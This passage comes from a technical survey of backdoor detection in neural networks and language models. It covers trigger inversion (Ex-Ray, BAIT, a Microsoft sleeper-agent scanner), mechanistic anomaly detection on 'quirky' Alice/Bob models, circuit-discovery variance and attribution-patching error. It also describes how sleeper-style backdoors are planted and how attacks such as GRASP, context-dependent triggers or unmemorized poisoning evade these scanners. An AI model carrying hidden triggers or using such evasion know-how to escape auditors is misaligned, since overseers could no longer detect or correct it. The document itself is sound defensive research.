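Ex-Ray, a method from Purdue, uses the model's internal activity to reject such false alarms. For a pair of classes, it finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped to make the model classify inputs from each class as the other. If a recovered trigger acts mostly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural difference between the classes. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

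An attacker can also make the search harder. Most inversion methods follow gradients toward the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, GRASP, that changes the model's response around triggered inputs so that the search fails but the backdoor still works. Triggers that are large or vary from input to input also hinder the search, because these methods are designed to find a small, consistent pattern.

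### Recovering triggers from language models

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because words cannot change gradually as pixels can, and a trigger may be several words long. A Purdue method called BAIT avoids this problem by looking for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "Click this link for more information". If BAIT adds "Click" to the end of many unrelated prompts, the backdoored model is likely to continue with the rest of the sentence each time. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and flags the model if the continuation of any of them varies unusually little across prompts. A normal model's continuation would depend more on the prompt.

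Reese and colleagues report that BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods. In TrojAI's April 2024 round for language models, BAIT and an SRI detector that looked for unusually memorized text both scored 1.00. But every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results of the top four detectors varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

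BAIT can reveal what a backdoor does without revealing its trigger, so it does not provide triggered inputs. Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues addressed this in early 2026 with *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which found that models with sleeper-style backdoors tend to memorize the examples that planted them. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text and looks for recurring strings that could be triggers. It then ranks them by how they affect the model's output probabilities and attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of a text. The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the backdoor's behavior, and without retraining the model.

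According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and outperformed BAIT. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner also recovered working triggers from most of six models that wrote insecure code. However, the scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. It also relies on memorization, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model they had trained themselves.

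Triggers that are situations are harder to recover than triggers that are particular phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers such as "the year is 2028", assuming the auditor already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce this behavior without the trigger, then interpreted these changes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features. One of their methods also used attributions to these features. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

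*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to output its own trigger. An auditor could test this output like any other candidate trigger, by adding it to ordinary prompts.

A recovered trigger may be useful even if it does not match the original exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An auditor could therefore use a substitute to create triggered prompts, but might mistake it for the attacker's trigger.

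Once triggered prompts are available, they can be easy to distinguish from other prompts by the model's internal activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Individual sparse-autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch. Identifying the features that controlled it required suppressing or activating features and checking whether the model's language changed.

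## Attribution patching on language models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

An auditor who cannot recover a trigger can instead use mechanistic anomaly detection to check each input as it arrives. This method flags an output if the model seems to have produced it for an unusual reason, and nobody has to understand the usual reasons first. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried this with attributions to attention heads in language models that follow a faulty rule when certain names appear in the prompt. The attributions often separated prompts with those names from prompts without them, but they did no better on average than activations. On one of the two models, they were close to chance on tasks other than arithmetic.

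### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it could predict the same picture because a thief is about to tamper with the cameras. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to look at how the model arrived at its prediction.

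Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average on a trusted set. For a new input x*, Christiano asks how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same mechanisms that explain the variation on the trusted set. This differs from ordinary outlier detection because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking input abnormally.

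Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism. Researchers therefore work on a practical version of the task, in which they try to detect individual anomalous inputs using a trusted set of inputs and no labeled anomalies.

Christiano suggested backdoors as a test case because the researcher knows which inputs trigger the abnormal mechanism. He expected recognizing a triggered input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing a triggered input. He also warned about false alarms. If the trusted set contains no robberies, a model that stops a thief in a clever new way keeps the diamond safe for an unusual reason, so a detector may flag it as readily as tampering.

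### Models with two ways of answering

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that suit this task. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. Each task has its own rule. For example:

- In addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one higher than it should be.
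- In natural language inference (NLI), the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not".
- In sentiment, the question is whether a review is positive. Bob checks whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words.
- In population, the question is whether a city has more than 30,000 people. Bob checks whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries.
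- In hemisphere, the question is whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. Bob checks whether it is in the Eastern one.
- In SciQ, the question is whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. Bob checks whether it appears in the accompanying passage.

Bob is sometimes right. Given "34 + 25 = 69", Alice answers "false" and Bob answers "true", but given "34 + 25 = 62", both answer "false". In the second case, they give the same answer for different reasons, as in the diamond example.

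Mallen and colleagues fitted an anomaly detector to activations from Alice's easy questions and reached an average AUROC of 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. But the detector could have achieved this score just by detecting that the name Alice was missing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made it harder for a detector to succeed by flagging unfamiliar names. They chose 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task. The trusted set contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. Every name in the test set was therefore new to the detector, so flagging all unfamiliar names would do no better than guessing.

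### From attention heads to an anomaly score

An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. Patching can measure a head's contribution to an answer, here by replacing its activation with its average, but it takes a separate run for every head. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from the gradient. For a head with activation a and average activation ā, the estimate is

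effect ≈ gradient · (ā − a)

where the gradient is taken with respect to a. Johnston and colleagues used the model's preference for "yes" over "no" as the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's activation is (3, 1), its average is (1, 2) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1). The change is (−2, 1), so the estimated effect is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.7. Replacing the activation would weaken the preference for "yes" by about 0.7.

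The estimate is exact only if the output responds linearly to the replacement. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the estimate's error as the gap between it and the effect of actually making the replacement. Nanda found the approximation decent for the outputs of single heads but bad for the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs.

Repeating the calculation for each head in a layer gives a vector of effects for each input. The detector measures how unusual a new vector is compared with the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues quantified this form of attribution spread with two outlier scores instead of variance.

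Mahalanobis distance is √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)), where v is the new vector and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the trusted vectors. It measures distance from the mean in standard deviations, accounting for correlations. Suppose two heads have attributions with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An input with attributions (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, while one with (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5. Each attribution in the second input is ordinary by itself, so checking each head against its own variance would not flag the input.

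Local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted vectors lie around the new vector with how densely they lie around its nearest neighbors. It is close to 1 for a typical input and larger for an isolated one. Suppose a head's trusted attributions form two tight groups, at −1 for one answer and +1 for the other. A new input with an attribution of 0 lies at the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0. But its nearest neighbors are about 1 away, and if they are only 0.05 from their own neighbors, its local outlier factor is about 20.

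### Results on ten tasks

The table gives AUROCs for separating Bob examples from Alice examples. The detectors use local outlier factor and combine the scores from all layers.

| Task | Mistral, attributions | Mistral, activations | Llama, attributions | Llama, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
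| Modular addition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.97 | not reported | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| NLI | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.730 | 0.762 |

On the nine Mistral tasks that both detectors share, attributions average 0.837 and activations 0.846. Attributions have a slightly higher overall average on Mistral only because theirs also includes squaring, which was easy. On Llama, activations had a slightly larger lead.

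Scores depended far more on the kind of task than on the choice between attributions and activations. Attributions averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.93 for Llama on arithmetic, but 0.76 and 0.53 on the other five tasks. Activations showed the same pattern, averaging 0.72 for Mistral and 0.56 for Llama on those five tasks.

The scoring rule also affected the results. With Mahalanobis distance, performance on Llama fell to 0.64 for attributions but only to 0.74 for activations. Trusted attributions may therefore form several groups or other irregular shapes that a mean and covariance describe badly.

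Johnston and colleagues also tried a detector inspired by the Anthropic probe that scored above 0.99 on a sleeper agent. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, so success on one planted behavior was a poor guide to success on another.

### Cases where only attributions worked

Attributions can be useful even with a lower average AUROC than activations if the two fail on different inputs. Johnston and colleagues found that, across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of two activation detectors, one using Mahalanobis distance and the other local outlier factor, had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.60 between the Mahalanobis detector on activations and the local outlier factor detector on attributions.

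In several cases, activations did no better than chance while attributions did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. The clearest example is NLI on Mistral, where attributions reached 0.96 and activations 0.51. Johnston and colleagues do not explain this result. The activations may contain so much information about the two sentences that it hides the small part that determines the answer. Attributions give weight to whatever affects the answer, so they may be less sensitive to the rest.

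EleutherAI reported a weaker version of this pattern in image classifiers in its first update on the project. Activations from a standard classifier could detect images subtly altered to fool it, with an AUROC of about 0.8. On a classifier trained to resist such images, activations did no better than chance, while attributions did slightly better.

Combining the two signals did not help. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations alone had averaged 0.871 in the first update. Joining activations and attributions into one vector gave 0.850, and averaging their anomaly scores gave 0.843.

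The results for individual tasks suggest that this happened because one signal outweighed the other in each case. The joined vector did about as badly on NLI as activations alone (0.47), probably because a layer has thousands of activations but only 32 heads. The averaged score did about as badly on sentiment as attributions alone (0.44).

An auditor who could pick the better detector for each task would average about 0.90 on the nine shared Mistral tasks in the table. But the auditor would need labeled Bob examples to pick it, and could use those to train an ordinary classifier instead.

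Attributions to attention heads may also have missed part of what switches the model from Alice's behavior to Bob's. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI replaced activations from Alice prompts with those from otherwise identical Bob prompts and estimated the effect of each connection between components. On several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward parts of layers 30 and 31, which contain no attention heads, seemed to play a large role in the switch. This method could not serve as a detector because it needs known Bob prompts, but it shows that the choice of components limits what attributions can reveal.

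### Names, labels and models that barely learned the rule

A detector can achieve a high AUROC without recognizing Bob's faulty reasoning. With a variety of names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations did worse on most tasks than it had with just Alice and Bob, sometimes much worse. This suggests that the earlier detectors relied partly on the names. New names remove the simplest shortcut, but the model still has to represent whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like, and a detector can respond to that alone.

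Mistral's results on modular addition are the best evidence that the detectors responded to the names. The model barely learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, yet the detectors scored 0.89 using attributions and 1.00 using activations. They must have responded to some difference other than the answers, most likely the names.

An auditor could benefit from noticing the trigger before it has any effect, but would also get false alarms if the model distinguished between names for harmless reasons.

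Comparing questions on which Alice and Bob agree with those on which they disagree also gives an ambiguous result. Attributions on Mistral averaged 0.844 where the two agree and 0.840 where they disagree. The similar averages are consistent with a detector of unusual reasons, which should work even if the answers are the same, but also with a detector of Bob-like names, which would work equally well in both cases.

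Two tasks had a severe imbalance in their correct answers. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In population, it was "true" for every easy question and "false" for every hard one, because the easy questions were about large cities. A detector fitted to "true" answers may flag Alice's correct "false" answers as anomalous.

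In the first update, attributions had an AUROC of only 0.38 on the SciQ questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so Bob's answers looked more normal than Alice's. Alice nearly always answers "false" on these questions, which makes Bob's answer "true", like the answers in the trusted set. This imbalance could explain the low AUROC. But the same detector reached 0.97 on disagreements in the population task, so imbalance does not always have this effect.

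Other low scores came from models that never learned the conditional behavior. Llama did not distinguish properly between the names on hard questions in the NLI, SciQ and hemisphere tasks, so there was little abnormal behavior to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such models, but their averages match the results for individual tasks only if these models are included. Without the three tasks, Llama's averages rise to 0.83 for attributions and 0.84 for activations.

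This does not fully explain the detectors' poor results. Llama learned Bob's rules for population and sentiment, and on these two tasks the detectors averaged 0.57 with attributions and 0.53 with activations. Mistral also clearly followed Bob's rule for sentiment, but attributions did worse than chance there. A model can therefore have a strong conditional behavior that neither kind of detector reliably finds.

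### Scoring a whole batch

So far, the detectors judged each input separately. EleutherAI also tested methods that look at the whole test set at once, without knowing which examples are Bob's. The best was a method called quantum entropy:

1. Rescale the vectors so that the trusted ones have the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Find the direction in which the new batch varies most after this rescaling. This is where it has the most variance in excess of the trusted set.
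3. Score each input by a mixture of its overall distance from the trusted average and its distance along this direction.

On Mistral's activations, this raised the average AUROC to 0.936, from 0.871 with Mahalanobis distance (0.816 in the 2025 paper). For attributions, the best average was 0.852 when scoring inputs one at a time and 0.840 when scoring the batch. According to the update's summary on LessWrong, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

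The batch method did help with attributions on some tasks. On population, with attributions from all layers combined, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.88 and quantum entropy 0.97. The extra information may have come from a difference in spread. In plots of the first layer for the same task, the attributions of Bob examples were "far more variable" along the main direction of variation than those of Alice examples, although the two did not form separate groups along it.

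This observation is close to a direct comparison of attribution variance between triggered and clean inputs. EleutherAI suggested that replacing a first-layer activation might remove the information that the name is Bob-like, and that the spread might reflect the size of Bob's errors. It did not check either idea or test the difference in variance as a detector. An auditor without labels could not compute the two variances separately, but could compare the variance of a new batch with the variance of the trusted set.

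Such a comparison needs a batch with many triggered inputs. In the made-up case from the first section, with 1 triggered input in 1,000, the variance rose by only 6%. It also helps if all triggered inputs deviate in the same direction. EleutherAI notes that Bob follows a single faulty rule on each task. This plausibly makes batch scoring easier than for a model with many kinds of abnormal behavior.

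Batch scoring also comes too late to prevent the first harmful output. Johnston and colleagues consider it suitable for gradually improving a detector, but not for high-stakes situations where the first anomaly must be caught.

### Why detection was harder on Llama

In its second update, EleutherAI looked for a reason that detection was worse on Llama. It measured how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob prompts were in each layer:

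S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / total variance

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and the total variance covers both kinds together. If S is 0.01, for example, the squared distance between the averages is 1% of the total variance.

This separation was lower for Llama than for Mistral, and it explained very well how Mahalanobis distance on activations performed. In the data that Johnston and colleagues later published, no detector of this kind did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when S was above 0.1. The notable exception was SciQ, which has imbalanced labels.

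This explanation is partly true by construction, because a method that measures distance between activations should work better when the activations are further apart. An auditor also can't use S to tell in advance whether the method will work, since computing S requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't require labels, but the variance of the model's output scores was only modestly related to S, with an R² of 0.21.

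EleutherAI measured how much changing the name shifted the model's preference between Alice's answer and Bob's. On Llama, detectors tended to do better where this shift was larger, but the relationship was weaker on Mistral. Llama was less confident than Mistral outside arithmetic, which may have made its conditional behavior weaker both inside the model and in its answers. Two models are too few to show whether detection generally gets harder as models become more capable.

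EleutherAI called the results discouraging and lowered the work's priority, but said it might resume it with a substantially new approach. In 2026, Keenan and colleagues also studied quirky models, using influence from trusted examples instead of attributions to attention heads.

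## Circuits that differ between prompts, through real switching or estimation noise

A component's attribution can differ between two prompts because the model processes them differently or because the estimate is unreliable. Researchers have found both causes when studying circuits. A circuit is the set of components, and usually the connections between them, that researchers credit with a behavior. They usually find one by scoring every component or connection on many prompts, averaging the scores and keeping the components or connections that score highest. Most of this work uses ordinary language models, so it shows how much attributions vary when nobody has planted a backdoor.

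### A feature that mattered in only one name order

In the indirect-object task, a model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. For "After Anna and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to", the answer is "Anna". Researchers call this order of names ABBA (Anna, Ben, Ben, Anna). If the sentence begins with "After Ben and Anna", the order is BABA and the answer is still "Anna".

The post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed important for this task across all prompts but was involved only in BABA prompts. As an invented example, suppose that removing such a feature lowers the model's preference for the right name by 0.6 on BABA prompts and by 0 on ABBA prompts. The average effect in a balanced dataset would be 0.3, which would make the feature look moderately important on every prompt. The standard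 deviation would also be 0.3, and a plot of the individual effects would show two separate groups.

The condition makes sense given how the model solves the task. *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* found that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and", whereas earlier research assumed that it tracks the positions of the names. In BABA prompts, the correct name comes after "and".

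Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and clustered the circuits by how much they shared. GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group. In a typical BABA circuit, four attention heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair, and a later head uses this mark to find the name and copy it to the output. In ABBA prompts the right name comes first, so the same later head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many small clusters that followed the wording of the prompt. An auditor who finds a switch in one model therefore can't assume that another model has it.

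The post's other example concerns steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect increased smoothly, but the effect went in the opposite direction on a significant fraction of the questions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the variance of such effects was somewhat correlated between two models, so part of the variance probably comes from the questions. Noise in the vector may be a smaller cause. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, for most of 36 datasets, vectors computed from 150 examples pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed from 500.

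### How much circuits change with the data and settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) provides the main evidence that variation can also come from the method. The study used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year.

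They first used exact patching on GPT-2 Small, replacing the activation on one connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt, in which a key word is different. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Exact patching has no approximation error, so this variation comes from the prompts and the corrupted versions paired with them. They then used edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections, and the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

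They mostly found circuits with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the original. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full model.

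| Change to the data | Overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts 100 times, with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Rephrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.56 means that they share about 72. Resampling changed the circuits more than rephrasing did, perhaps because resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts each time and repeats others, so each dataset contains less information. Méloux and colleagues also did not rephrase the subject-verb prompts, so the averages for resampling and rephrasing cover different tasks.

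Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On the year task, one setting gave the instruction-tuned Llama a circuit of 10 connections, only 3 of which were in the 28-connection reference circuit. The overlap was 0.086, but part of the difference is due to size, since the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the reference circuit had contained all 10 connections. On the indirect-object task, every setting gave this model a circuit that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits explain so little of the model's behavior, their instability is weak evidence that a good circuit would be unstable.

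Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word representations, and different amounts of noise led to different circuits. An auditor who compares inputs should therefore corrupt them all in the same way. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The choice of attribution method can matter more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found an average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, but only 0.23 between circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another method. Component size matters too. They kept the top 10% of components for each prompt and measured what share of these appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% for attention heads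 and whole feed-forward blocks, but 3.9% for individual neurons. An auditor who compares neurons would therefore see large differences between almost any two prompts.

### Unstable estimates and different mechanisms

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace the instability to several causes and find a remedy for one. They attribute some of the change under resampling to how EAP-IG weights gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the unweighted average of the gradients, even if most of the change happened in one step. Their method, CEAP, weights each step's gradient by how much the activation changed in that step.

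Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1. CEAP gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, which is how much the output changes through this activation. In tests with four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more.

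Circuits still differed between phrasings with CEAP, and Wu and colleagues attribute these differences to the model. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for individual subject-verb prompts formed two groups, each covering several sentence templates. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Since a task can have any number of phrasings, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

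This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after rephrasing. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An averaged circuit can stay the same while combining several mechanisms.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. Their measure of faithfulness is 1 if a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. On Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was therefore faithful to both tasks because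 it combined two mechanisms, but its high scores alone could not distinguish this from a single shared mechanism.

Wu and colleagues also found variation that is mostly an artifact of dividing by numbers close to zero. They measured a circuit's unfaithfulness on one prompt as |1 − q/Q|, where Q is how much the full model's output changes between the corrupted and original prompts, and q is the same change for the circuit. If Q is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the unfaithfulness is 0.25. If Q is 0.01 and q is 0.21, they still differ by 0.2, but the unfaithfulness is 20. Some real prompts scored this high, usually because Q was close to zero. Attributions divided by the size of the model's response could produce false outliers in the same way.

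### Clustering prompts by their attributions

Clustering attributions might separate prompts that use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested this after establishing which prompts probably do. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example with two or three people in the indirect-object sentence, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested each circuit on another variant of the same task. A circuit failed only if it performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the noise estimated by resampling.

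Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. These 7 pairs are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

To cluster the prompts, Rai and colleagues kept the connections that accounted for 99% of each prompt's attribution, compressed each resulting pattern to 20 numbers and grouped similar prompts. In all 7 pairs, the two variants fell mostly into different clusters, and at least 87% of the prompts were in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. Circuits from different clusters clearly covered different variants in 4 of the 7 pairs, while circuits from random groups showed a boundary between variants in 2. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

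This is a direct use of attribution spread on language models, and it worked best where the mechanisms differed most. But Rai and colleagues specified the number of clusters because an automatic criterion had split the data too finely, and an auditor would not know how many to specify.

### Errors from curved responses

Because attribution patching extrapolates from the gradient, it can be badly wrong if the output responds along a curve instead of a straight line. For a replacement that changes the activation by δ, the error is

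exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes.

For example, suppose the output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large a, and patching replaces a = 6 with a = 0. The output falls by about 0.50, but attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.015 because the curve is almost flat at 6. *AtP* (2024) identified this problem in attention heads. When a head attends almost entirely to one word, its gradient can be close to zero even if a replacement would redirect its attention, so attribution patching can miss an important head.

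*When Attribution Patching Lies*, from June 2026, adds the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, which takes about one extra backward pass for each component. In the example, this raises the predicted fall only to 0.06, because the replacement is too large for a single correction. Dividing the replacement into five steps and correcting each one predicts a fall of 0.49. The table shows the paper's results for attention heads. Errors are averaged over the five components with the largest exact effects and given as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

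| Model and task | No correction | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Five steps removed most of the error on the indirect-object task for GPT-2 and Llama. A single correction overshot on Pythia and more than doubled the error. Large errors remained on factual recall even with five steps.

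The curvature comes mainly from the layers after the component, so an auditor can't predict the error from the component alone. The paper instead computes a warning score by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. The score is about 3 in the S-curve example. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. In one GPT-2 case, the uncorrected estimate ranked an important head 27th instead of 7th. The head's score was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th.

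### Checks for noise, error and real switching

When attributions differ between prompts, the cause may be sampling noise, approximation error or a real change of mechanism, and an auditor can check for each.

An auditor can measure sampling noise by repeating the estimate on the same input and redrawing everything random, such as the corrupted prompt or the added noise. A gradient estimate with fixed settings has no randomness, so repeating it gives the same number. If a head's attributions have a variance of 0.25 across prompts, and repeated estimates on a single prompt have an average variance of 0.20, then differences between prompts can account for only 0.05 of the variance. For averages and whole circuits, the auditor can measure sampling noise by resampling the dataset.

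Checking for approximation error requires comparing estimates with exact patching, but comparing a few components may be enough. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. Zhang, Zheng and Wang therefore measured a small sample exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly measure the components with the largest estimates.

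They also found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so averaging over more prompts does not remove it. An error that is identical on every prompt does not add to attribution spread, but one that differs between two groups of prompts can look like a switch between circuits. The auditor should therefore patch the suspected component exactly on some prompts from each group. If the difference between the groups disappears, it came from the approximation.

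To test for a real change of mechanism, the auditor can name an input property that seems to explain the difference and check whether it predicts the attributions on new prompts. For the feature in the indirect-object task, the property is name order, and pairs of new sentences that differ only in that order would make a good test. The prompts must be new because an auditor who tries many properties on the same prompts will eventually find a match by chance. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* also raises this risk. If an auditor tests 20 irrelevant properties independently at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false match is 64%. A real trigger may also fail the test on new prompts if the auditor cannot name it or has too few triggered prompts.

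Even a difference that passes every check is not evidence of a backdoor, just as the commuting pattern in the bike-rental model was not. If a trusted set contained only ABBA prompts, a detector that identified changes of mechanism perfectly would flag every BABA prompt, even though GPT-2 Small can find the right name in both orders.

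## Sleeper-style triggers in language models, tested by influence from trusted examples

Detectors that compare attributions to attention heads or neurons depend on which components the researcher chooses to score. Keenan and colleagues avoid this choice by attributing each output to trusted examples. If a model answers a new input in its usual way, small parameter changes that affect that answer should also affect its answers to trusted examples. On language models with planted triggers, this method separated triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly. But the triggered replies were so unusual that a simple text search would have done at least as well, so other tests provide better evidence for the method.

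### Influence as a covariance

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training minimizes Σ βᵢℓᵢ(w), where w stands for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i (how badly the model predicts it), and every weight βᵢ is 1. Training ends at parameters w*. The influence of example i on a quantity φ, such as the loss on another example, is the rate at which φ changes as βᵢ increases:

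influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇φ and ∇ℓᵢ are gradients with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. In a model with one parameter, if ∇φ = 3, ∇ℓᵢ = 2 and H = 10, the influence is −3 × 2 / 10 = −0.6. Giving the example 1% more weight would lower φ by about 0.006.

This formula fails for neural networks because some parameter changes leave the loss unchanged, so H has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single point w* with a cloud of nearby parameters. Each point in the cloud has a probability proportional to

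exp(−Σ βᵢℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where γ controls how closely the cloud surrounds the trained model. The influence of example i is now the rate at which the average of φ over the cloud changes, and this equals

influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

When βᵢ rises, parameters with a high loss on example i become less probable. If φ also tends to be high at those parameters, the average of φ falls. A researcher can therefore estimate influence by sampling parameters and recording losses, without computing H.

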